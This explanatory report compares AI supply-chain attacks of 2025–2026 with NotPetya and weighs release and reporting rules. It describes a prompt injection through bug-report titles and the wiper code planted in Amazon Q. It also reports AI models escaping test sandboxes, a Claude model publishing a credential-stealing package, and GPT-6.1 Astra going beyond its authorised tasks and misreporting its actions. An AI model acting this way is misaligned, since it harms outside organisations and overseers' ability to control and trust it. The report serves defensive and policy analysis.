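The harmful changes to ChatGPT, Grok and Claude in 2025 came from inside the companies that supply them. Outsiders have also put malicious code into AI tools, mostly by the methods they use against other software. AI agents, which take actions such as running commands or installing software, add a further risk because they can fetch malicious code while doing what their users asked. In 2026 an AI model published a malicious package during a security test that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

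### The wiper that failed in Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker put code meant to destroy users' data into Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant that people add to the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes this to an access token (a credential that programs use in place of a password) with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to change the assistant's public source code, and Amazon's release system automatically included the change in the next version.

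The change entered the source code on 13 July and went out to users in version 1.84.0 on 17 July, according to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*. Security researchers warned about it on 23 July, and Amazon released a clean version the next day.

JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the code the attacker added would have started Amazon's AI agent and asked it, in English, for commands to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. This method is less dependable than a conventional wiper like NotPetya, since the model might have refused or got the commands wrong, but it may be harder for antivirus software to recognise.

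Amazon found that the attacker's code never ran because it contained a syntax error. TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports nearly one million installations of the assistant, but that total covers all versions. VS Code normally updates its extensions automatically, so many active users probably received the malicious version.

The attacker's mistake probably also explains why the code lasted six days. A working wiper would have drawn complaints within hours. The instruction sat in public source code for ten days before anyone raised the alarm, which is evidence against the idea that outsiders quickly spot bad changes in open software.

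### How a bug report could take over Cline

Cline is another AI programming tool. In December 2025 its developers set up Anthropic's Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub, the website that hosts the program's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the machine where it read the reports.

An outsider could therefore write instructions for Claude in the title of a bug report. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for placing text where an AI system will read it and treat it as an instruction. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and three co-authors, traces the weakness to the design of language models. Traditional software keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles, but a language model receives its supplier's instructions, the user's request and any document it looks up as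 one continuous text, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read.

Like prompt injection, the flaw behind EternalBlue made computers run part of an incoming message. Microsoft could patch that flaw, but Schneier and his co-authors don't think anyone can repair prompt injection in current language models.

Cline's maker described what happened next in *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026). The machine that sorted bug reports could not change Cline's code, but it shared temporary storage with the system that published new versions every night. An attacker could leave altered files there and steal the publishing system's credentials when it used them. *Post-mortem* does not show that anyone did exactly this, but the February attacker used one of the credentials that the weakness had exposed.

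A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the problem to Cline's developers on 1 January 2026, and they did nothing until he published it on 9 February. They then removed the AI sorter within half an hour and began replacing their credentials, but they deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. On 17 February, someone used the token they should have deleted to publish a new version of Cline.

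The only change in that version was an added command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Rizwan considers the program harmless, but few people want an agent on their computer that they didn't install. Whoever added that command could just as easily have installed a wiper, which would have done far more harm.

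### Stolen credentials at LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a package that lets a program use AI models from many providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The malware looked for passwords, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attackers.

Accounts disagree on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the registry and received the first complaint 79 minutes after the upload. If the versions had been available for only about 40 minutes, PyPI would have removed the package before anyone complained.

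PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads. InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) gives only 40,000, possibly because that count covers a shorter period or one of the two versions. The larger figure fits the package's normal traffic:

- LiteLLM usually has about 1,700 installations a minute.
- 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes is about 780 a minute, or 46% of the usual rate.

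PyPI infers that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The rest were presumably set to install a specific older version. Neither count equals the number of computers involved, since automated systems often download the same package many times a day.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company's engineers, who were the first to report the attack, found it. A plugin in Cursor, an AI code editor, had installed the new version as a component of something else, without the engineers intending it. The malware ran whenever a Python program started, and it then started another Python program, so copies multiplied until the computer crashed. Without this bug in the malware, the theft might have continued for much longer.

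The malware in LiteLLM could also spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers that are managed together and that many companies use to run their software. If it found a suitable credential, it read every secret stored in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on each server. NotPetya similarly used administrators' passwords to spread, but the LiteLLM malware was meant to leave the servers working.

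LiteLLM's official ready-made installation specified fixed versions of its components, so customers who used it were not affected. For everyone else, the main protection was PyPI blocking the package after 13 users reported it.

### From one supplier to the next

LiteLLM was one of several targets in a longer campaign. Its developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner the developers used to check their own code. Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy to packages on npm, then to the internal GitHub accounts of Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, then to the security company Checkmarx, and then to LiteLLM. The attackers used credentials stolen from one supplier's users to get into the next supplier, whereas NotPetya did not take over other companies' updates in this way.

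On 30 April the campaign reached PyTorch Lightning, an AI training toolkit with over 11 million downloads a month. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two malicious versions stole developers' credentials as soon as a program loaded the package. The malware then tried to write itself into every GitHub project it could change with the stolen credentials, signing the changes so that they seemed to come from Anthropic's Claude Code. It also altered npm packages on the developer's computer, so that when the developer next published one, its users would get the malware too.

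The security company Resecurity dates the two uploads to between 12:45 and 13:27 UTC, and reports that automated scanners noticed something wrong at about 13:30. PyPI blocked both versions within hours, according to Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, but a precise time and a count of downloads are lacking. A rough estimate is possible if users took the newest version as often as LiteLLM's did:

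- 11 million downloads a month is about 255 a minute, of which 45% is about 115.
- 45 minutes at that rate gives about 5,000 downloads, and three hours gives about 21,000.

Accounts differ on whether this was a worm. Makari, in *Popular PyTorch Lightning Package Compromised by Mini Shai-Hulud*, calls it the same worm that had already spread through npm. Costa points out that the second version came within roughly an hour of the first and removed messages the attacker had used for testing, which suggests a person working by hand. Both can be right, because the malware copied itself into projects automatically, but people seem to have chosen the large targets and published the malicious versions. Spreading through npm also depended on a developer releasing a package. This reliance on people makes it much slower than NotPetya, which spread without human help after infecting the first machine.

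In both the LiteLLM and Lightning attacks, the attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded malicious versions straight to the registry. Neither project's GitHub page showed a matching release, so anyone who compared the registry with GitHub would have seen the problem. M.E.Doc's customers had no public record to check their updates against.

Public discussion of the attacks was easier to sabotage. When FutureSearch's warning appeared on LiteLLM's GitHub page, someone with control of the owner's account closed it, and hundreds of automated accounts filled the discussion with junk. On Lightning's page, a project account closed a researcher's warning after about a minute and replied with a mocking picture. It is also unclear how the attackers got into Lightning's accounts. The developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), still listed the cause as under investigation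 at its last revision on 12 May.

| Case | Bad version available | Who received it | Harm | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | About 6 days | Unknown, out of nearly 1 million installations | None, according to Amazon | The attacker's own mistake |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 downloads | An unwanted program | The attacker's choice of program |
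| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads | Exposed credentials, total unknown | Users' reports, fixed versions |
| Lightning, April 2026 | Probably a few hours at most | Unknown | Exposed credentials, total unknown | Automated scanners |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 5 days for the June backdoor | M.E.Doc ran on about 1 million computers | More than $10 billion, by the White House's estimate | Very little |

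### Agents that install what they read

The malicious code in those four cases came through a supplier's own releases. An AI agent can also bring in code that no supplier has released, because it reads instructions on the web and acts on them.

Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt on their websites to describe their products to AI systems. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) discusses an experiment with these files by researchers at an Israeli startup. The researchers scanned 6,214 websites of defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, and found 8,265 of the files, since many sites had two. On 120 of the sites, or about 2%, one file referred to a package or web address that nobody had registered.

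Anyone could have registered those names. The researchers registered a handful and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a computer ran them. The first contact came within an hour from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which program had started the installation, which showed that AI coding agents were involved, including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes.

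This is good evidence that agents at real companies follow websites' instructions to install packages. It doesn't measure how often they do so, because the researchers could not see the agents that read the same files and installed nothing. The counts also don't show whether a person approved the command first. A developer who copied the command from the same page would have installed the same package. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, says that the people supervising agents don't question suppliers' documentation either.

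Hertz distinguishes this from prompt injection, in which someone plants a malicious instruction. Here a real company may have written a sensible instruction that becomes dangerous later, when an outsider claims the name it mentions. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not flag this one.

Schneier expects attackers to exploit abandoned package names and compares the risk to SolarWinds. Both attacks depend on trust in a supplier, but the SolarWinds backdoor went to every customer who installed the update. A malicious package under an abandoned name would reach only users whose agents read a particular website and follow the line that mentions the package. An attacker would have to claim many names, or one on a very popular site, to reach as many companies.

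### The package that Claude published

AI suppliers test how dangerous their models could be by asking them to break into practice systems. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during such tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusion, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

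In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Mythos 5 wrote a malicious Python package and uploaded it to PyPI. Willison (2026) recounts that a security company installed the package as part of its routine malware checks on new packages, and the package sent some of the company's credentials back to Claude. Other automated scanners had it removed after an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. A news report collected by the AI Incident Database also attributes the removal to PyPI's automated defences.

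Fifteen systems is very few compared with LiteLLM's downloads, even though scanners and users took only about two and a half times as long to get LiteLLM blocked. The number was probably so low because Claude's package was new and had no users. According to PyPI, its users create 700 to 800 new projects every day, and most malware arrives as a new package that the attacker hopes someone will install. Malware hidden in a popular package, or in M.E.Doc, immediately reaches people who already use the software.

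The incident does show that a model can carry out several steps of a supply-chain attack without a person directing each one. If a model stole a popular project's publishing credentials, as human attackers did with Cline's and LiteLLM's, it could deliver the same package to many more users.

Claude's package got into a security company, one of the scanning firms that companies rely on when they wait before installing updates. LiteLLM's developers also seem to have been compromised through a security scanner. Companies still need these tools, but computers that run suspicious packages shouldn't hold valuable credentials.

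### Prompt injection and NotPetya's stages

Schneier and his co-authors describe prompt injection as the first of seven steps in a longer attack, and object to treating it as a single trick. They compare such attacks with Stuxnet and, briefly, with NotPetya. What investigators found about NotPetya in 2017 fits the seven steps well.

| Step | NotPetya | Attack on an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | A backdoored M.E.Doc update | Instructions hidden in an email, web page or invitation |
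| Privilege escalation | An administrator's stolen login | Text that talks the model out of its safety training |
| Reconnaissance | Lists of computers on the network | Finding out which tools and data the assistant can use |
| Persistence | A backdoor that starts with each update check | Instructions that stay in the assistant's memory or the user's mailbox |
| Command and control | Orders fetched through M.E.Doc's server | New instructions fetched from the internet |
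| Lateral movement | Copies placed on other computers | Messages to the user's contacts |
| Objective | Unreadable disks | Theft, fraud or control of the computer |

Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence. In one experiment, a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions led Google's assistant to start a video call and secretly broadcast the user, who had only asked about upcoming meetings. *Here Comes the AI Worm* reports another experiment, in which an email made an AI assistant copy the malicious text and private data into later emails, infecting the recipients' assistants as well.

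The email experiment is the closest thing to a self-spreading attack on AI assistants that the Schneier on Security essay describes in detail, but it was much more limited than NotPetya. The text spread only when the user asked for a new email and sent it. The essay calls the spread "sublinear", presumably meaning that new infections slowed over time, whereas NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds. Neither experiment demonstrated reconnaissance or command and control.

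The comparison is therefore useful for finding places to interrupt an attack, but it is little help in predicting how fast one would spread. An assistant that could send emails without asking the user would remove the main limit on the email worm's spread. The worm would still work only on recipients whose assistants were vulnerable to the same text, much as EternalBlue worked only on unpatched computers.

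### How close these cases came to NotPetya

None of these cases combined NotPetya's reach, automatic spread and destructiveness. The LiteLLM malware had the first two, at least in part, since it reached many machines and tried to spread through whole clusters. The code in Amazon Q was destructive, but it did not run and could not copy itself to other computers.

LiteLLM's attackers seem to have lacked a motive to wipe servers more than the ability to do it. An attacker with a backdoor that fully controls every server in a cluster can erase them all, but thieves gain more by leaving them running. A government that wanted to cause damage would not have that reason to hold back.

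PyPI's quick response also gives only limited protection. Blocking a package after two and a half hours stops new downloads but not malware already spreading inside a company, and Maersk lost nearly its whole network in seven minutes. Stolen credentials also keep working after the package is removed. LiteLLM and Lightning both told affected users to replace every password and key on their machines, and any they missed could let attackers into another supplier, as the token that Cline forgot to delete did.

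## Does the comparison hold for AI, and what controls follow from it?

NotPetya did so much damage because Intellect Service had many customers who trusted its updates, its program had extensive rights on their computers, and the malware spread by itself and quickly destroyed data. Large AI suppliers meet some of these conditions more fully than Intellect Service did, and others hardly at all.

### Reach, trust and privileges

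The attackers needed a worm to get from one computer in Odessa to the rest of Maersk. The supplier of a popular chatbot reaches hundreds of millions of people directly, so a harmful change could affect all of them without having to spread from one computer to another.

AI models are also harder to inspect than conventional software. Within about a week of the attack, ESET had analysed M.E.Doc's updates and found the backdoor. Researchers can identify what some parts of a model respond to, but they can't examine its billions of weights and certify that it has no hidden behaviour. Even the supplier has to rely on tests of how the model behaves.

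Users have one protection that M.E.Doc's customers lacked, because they know that chatbots make mistakes. Users who check answers before acting on them will catch some of the bad ones, whatever caused them. This protection probably weakens as the answers improve.

The comparison fits some AI products better than others because their privileges vary so much. A chatbot in a browser can't access the user's files, so a bad version can harm people only through what it leads them to believe and do. A programming agent often has all the rights of the developer who started it, including access to source code, cloud accounts and publishing credentials, which makes it much closer to M.E.Doc on the Odessa computer. Suppliers are also moving towards agents. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI designed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned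 to release in October 2026, to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

### Spread, speed and visibility

The comparison is weakest on spread. No known attack through an AI product has copied itself across companies as NotPetya copied itself across Maersk, and the experimental email worm still needed people to press "send". But AI models may spread attacks themselves. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute.

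A worm driven by a hosted model would have a weakness that NotPetya did not. Every copy of NotPetya ran on its own, whereas an agent on a hosted model needs the supplier's servers for each decision, so the supplier can stop it by cutting off access. This works only if the supplier notices in time and the agent has not already installed ordinary malware, which would keep running. It doesn't work if the attackers have downloaded the model.

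A recent incident at OpenAI suggests how quickly a supplier can react. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Automatic detection was fairly fast, but the response took far longer than NotPetya needed to disable Maersk. A customer whose agent misbehaved would probably need longer still, because OpenAI was watching its own system.

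A bad change to an ordinary chatbot may reach users faster than NotPetya did, but it usually does harm more slowly because a person has to read the answer and act on it. The harm is also less visible than a locked screen, and the supplier may need weeks to find the fault.

### Undoing a version and undoing its effects

A supplier can roll back a bad software update or AI model, but that does not undo the harm already done. Intellect Service apparently replaced a bad version by accident with its clean update in May, but nobody could undo what the attackers had already done through the backdoor by the time the company learned of it. The only advantage of a hosted model here is that its supplier can roll it back faster and for every user at once. OpenAI, for example, restored the old GPT-4o in about a day.

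How far the effects can be undone depends on what the model did:

- If an agent deleted files, their owner can restore them from a backup that the agent could not reach.
- If it leaked a password, the owner can make the password worthless by changing it. Nobody can do that for medical records or trade secrets.
- If it gave bad advice or rejected a job applicant, someone may be able to correct the decision, but only if records show which version of the model produced it.
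- If someone copied the model's weights, the supplier cannot get the copies back.

A faulty model may also have produced training data for another model, which can keep the fault after the supplier withdraws the original. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that closely related models can pass on faults in this way even when the data look harmless.

Suppliers and customers can let an agent read files and draft changes freely but require a person's approval before it deletes data, publishes software, sends money or transmits secrets. This takes far less time than approving every step, and people are more likely to pay attention if the requests are rare. A log kept outside the agent's reach should record each action and the model version behind it. Without such a log, a company that learns of a fault can't tell which actions it affected, so it has to recheck all of them or none.

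### Correcting afterwards, checking first or limiting the damage

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that correcting problems after they develop is normally enough. He argues that a rule guarding against every imaginable disaster also prevents benefits nobody has thought of yet, and that these losses go unseen because the products never exist. He prefers remedies such as lawsuits, product recalls, consumer-protection law and competition, but makes an exception for harm that is likely, immediate and irreversible or catastrophic.

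The GPT-4o episode supports him, since OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days because users complained, without a regulator intervening. NotPetya supports him less well. Intellect Service seems to have compensated nobody, and Merck waited more than six years for its last insurers to settle. AI suppliers are much richer than a family firm in Kyiv, but a victim can sue only after discovering the harm and its cause, and someone who received subtly worse advice for a month may never discover either.

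*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, proposes that suppliers assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, and decide how to release it based on the risks they find. The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that suppliers struggle to prevent misuse after a model is released, and that those abilities can spread quickly.

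OpenAI used a staged release for its language model GPT-2, publishing it in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, explains that the pauses gave researchers time to study misuse. No strong evidence of misuse had emerged by the time OpenAI published the largest version. Supporters of staged release can say that the caution had little downside, and critics can say that it was unnecessary. This case doesn't settle the question, because GPT-2 may have been too weak to do much harm.

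California nearly made some of these checks compulsory in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required testing and a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, as Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* recounts. The veto meant nobody could test Kwon's prediction, which deserves some suspicion because OpenAI would have had to follow the rules.

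In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should prioritise resilience, preparing society to withstand failures they can't predict, instead of relying on control over a few powerful models. They place many defences outside the model because it often lacks the context to distinguish harmful use from harmless use. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model can't distinguish them, but an email filter may detect the fraud. They also favour established security methods, such as giving AI systems only the access they need.

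Narayanan and Kapoor object to policies that would keep advanced AI in a few hands, partly because many applications would then depend on the same models and a single flaw would expose them all. They compare this to the worms that spread through Windows in the 2000s. NotPetya is a later example of the same problem. Of the three arguments, theirs fits the Maersk evidence best, since restricting administrator logins would probably have protected most of the company's computers even if no one had found the backdoor.

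But adding a second supplier protects against outages while making leaks more likely. Suppose each of two AI suppliers has an independent 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. A company that can switch between them has only a 0.04% chance (0.02²) of both failing that year. If both can read the company's secrets, however, the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 2% to nearly 4% (1 − 0.98²). A sensible precaution would be to keep one supplier in reserve and give it no confidential data until it is needed.

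The three positions are partly compatible. Thierer's exception for irreversible harm could cover an agent that can wipe a company's servers, and relying on resilience doesn't rule out testing. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly someone will notice a fault, how much of the harm is reversible, and what is lost by delaying.

### A faulty release to everyone and to 1%

The value of releasing an update to a small group first depends on how people discover the fault. Suppose 240 million people use an AI product each day, spread evenly over 24 hours. This figure is invented and well below ChatGPT's weekly total. A release to everyone then produces 10 million user-days (one person's use on one day) an hour, and a release to 1% produces 100,000.

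Assume also that the supplier recognises a fault after 1,000 reports and then takes some time to remove it. The exposure is:

E = n / q + s × D × R

Here n is the number of reports needed, q is the share of exposed user-days that lead to a report, s is the share of users with the new version, D is the number of daily users, and R is the time in days between recognising the fault and removing it. The first term doesn't contain s. If it takes a million exposed user-days to produce enough reports, a smaller release only delays reaching that total. It does, however, reduce the exposure that builds up while the supplier is removing the fault.

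Suppose an obvious fault, such as praise for Hitler, produces one report per 1,000 user-days, and a subtle one produces one per million. The table compares a release to everyone at once with one that goes to 1% of users for three days and then to everyone. The figures in brackets are cases of serious harm if the fault causes one per 100,000 user-days.

| Release and removal time | Obvious fault | Subtle fault |
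|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once, removed in 24 hours | 241 million user-days (2,410) | 1,240 million (12,400) |
| Everyone at once, removed in 1 hour | 11 million (110) | 1,010 million (10,100) |
| 1% for three days, removed in 24 hours | 3.4 million (34) | 1,240 million (12,400) |

For the obvious fault, the small stage cuts exposure by about 99%, because the supplier recognises the fault after ten hours, when 99% of users still have the old version. Faster removal also greatly reduces exposure, which supports Thierer's argument when it is applied to faults that people can see.

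Neither measure does much about the subtle fault. The first 1% of users produce only about seven reports in three days, so the supplier sees nothing alarming and releases the version to everyone, which delays the same harm by three days.

A supplier can compare the two groups of users instead of waiting for complaints. If each person with the new version rated one answer a day, the supplier would collect 2.4 million ratings daily. If 1% of ratings are normally negative, chance would move that share by about 0.006 percentage points (√(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 2,400,000) ≈ 0.000064), so even a rise from 1% to 1.02% would stand out. Intellect Service had no comparable way to observe its customers.

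Comparing an updated system with the old version reveals a problem only if the supplier measures something that the problem makes worse. Users' opinions, for example, did not get worse with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The comparison would also miss a backdoor that, like the one in M.E.Doc, stays idle until everyone has the update.

The stages also have to apply to the supplier's own staff, since xAI's review process did not stop someone from changing Grok's prompt in May 2025. A supplier could set its software to reject any change to the weights or system prompt that has not gone through the first stage, and require two people to approve an exception. Otherwise an intruder with one employee's credentials can bypass the stages and release a change to all users at once.

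### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. In some tests it also did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint adds that the model relied on outside tools when that was unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in which the model gave up less often on difficult tasks, a tendency the company calls "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users about its work. Persistence is useful in an agent that works alone for hours, but a persistent agent may also be more likely to carry on past a limit.

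These faults are serious because an agent that exceeds its permission weakens any limit on its privileges, and one that misreports its actions makes it harder to find out what needs undoing. OpenAI had tests for both faults and found them before customers had the model, whereas it had no tests for flattery in April 2025. This is good evidence that checks before release can catch a fault that the supplier has thought to look for.

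OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weaker evidence that voluntary checks are enough. OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and judged the results, and outsiders don't know how close the model came to passing. A release decision also protects only the public. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still being tested inside the company, so holding back a release would not have prevented the break-in.

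The delay seems to have harmed customers little, since OpenAI had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, only the week before. A delay could do more harm to customers waiting for a fix.

### When the update is a security fix

Slow releases also delay security fixes. Suppose attackers have found a way to make an agent obey instructions hidden in web pages, and they harm one in every million users each day. With 240 million daily users, that is 240 cases a day. If the supplier gives its fix to only 1% of users for the first three days, the other 99% suffer about 713 cases in that time (240 × 3 × 0.99).

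If the fix itself had an obvious fault like the one in the table, the three-day stage would prevent 2,376 cases (2,410 − 34). The delay allows 713 cases, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of such a fault is above 30% (713 ÷ 2,376). Few suppliers would release a fix they trusted so little. A 12-hour stage would still catch the obvious fault, which was recognisable within ten hours, and allows only about 119 cases, so it is worthwhile if the chance is above 5%.

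As with ordinary software, different changes to an AI system need different waiting periods. A supplier could release urgent fixes within hours and hold new abilities back for weeks. Attackers would then have good reason to disguise a malicious change as an urgent fix, so the fast route needs at least as much protection as the slow one.

Rolling a model back is often the quickest remedy, because the supplier has already tested the old version. But the old version lacks every fix made since. If the supplier bundled those fixes with the change that caused the fault, it may have to choose between keeping the fault and reopening a vulnerability.

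### How fast suppliers have to report

The current rules for large AI developers mostly concern planning and reporting. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for suppliers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines by type of harm. California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed bill, has been in force since January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) gives the enacted text. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives the amended text.

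| Rules | First report due | Clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Learns that its model was involved |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Learns that its model was involved |
| EU code, a death | 10 days | Learns that its model was involved |
| EU code, other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Learns that its model was involved |
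| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident happened |
| White House accord | None | Not applicable |

California and New York also require a warning to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York still requires the 72-hour report as well, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

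New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) and *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) both emphasise. But the definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline, and it is almost the same in both states. Theft or alteration of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of conduct by the model. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases a catastrophic risk.

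Read literally, these definitions exclude the flattering GPT-4o, both Grok incidents and the month when Anthropic's models gave worse answers. A stolen model wouldn't count either until it hurt someone. Even an incident on NotPetya's scale might not be reportable at first, because a company could take weeks to establish that the damage had passed $1 billion. Maersk didn't publish an estimate of its losses until August, and much of what it lost was business, which may not count as damage to property.

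The laws also apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In January 2026 OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known developers in that group, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). New York now expects Anthropic to register as well. The makers of Cline and LiteLLM, whose tools carried malicious code in 2026, are not among these developers, and a firm like Intellect Service would not be either.

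The EU code is broader. It counts the theft of model weights as a serious breach even if no one is hurt, and a supplier must report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect its model was involved in an incident. Suppliers that sign the code also agree to withhold, withdraw or recall a model if its risks are unacceptable, and the code lists gradual access as one possible safeguard. If they deliberately change a model in a way that undermines their earlier safety assessment, they must complete a new assessment before releasing the change.

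Of the code's rules, that last one comes closest to addressing the problem M.E.Doc's customers had, but it depends on the supplier recognising that a change matters, and OpenAI had expected its April 2025 update to be subtle. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, including by ordering recalls.

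Unlike SB 1047, California's SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut their models down. A State Assembly analysis noted this difference in a 2025 draft, and it remains in the enacted law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents. New York's law has a similar requirement, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

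### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord is voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the arrangement.

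One of the accord's promises is to prevent models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, which is relevant after the incidents of summer 2026. An outside auditor might also notice that a supplier lets one employee change a prompt for everybody. But according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method, so one company's audit may be much easier to pass than another's.

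The accord's wording, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits the companies to identify and resolve problems "promptly", but sets no deadline and doesn't require them to tell anyone outside the company. It allows that governments might later turn the promises into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with a presidential order from June, which set up voluntary government scrutiny of advanced models before release. That order is closer to the position of Anderljung and colleagues, although a supplier can still decline the scrutiny.

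### What a report can do after several days

A report filed at New York's 72-hour deadline cannot stop anything that spreads as fast as NotPetya. The deadline is more than 600 times as long as the seven minutes NotPetya took at Maersk, and xAI's July incident was over in 16 hours. Only automatic limits and the supplier's own staff can act in time on faults like these.

Reports are more useful when an attack has several stages. Forty days passed between the XData outbreak and NotPetya, and 37 between the LiteLLM theft and the attack on PyTorch Lightning. A warning within three or even 15 days would have left time to replace stolen credentials or examine the update system. An authority that receives reports from several suppliers can also spot a weakness they share, which none of them could see alone. Under the EU code, suppliers should provide a root-cause analysis and a final report within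 60 days of resolving an incident, and must keep their records for at least five years.

The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would give authorities more of these early warnings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill text from July, uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion to define catastrophic risk. But according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a non-lawyer, three of its four triggers for a 72-hour report require no harm. Unauthorised access to weights or loss of control over a model would be enough. On that reading, a supplier would have to report any model that broke out of its test environment. This could produce many reports of trivial escapes, but it would also cover near misses of the same kind as XData in May 2017.

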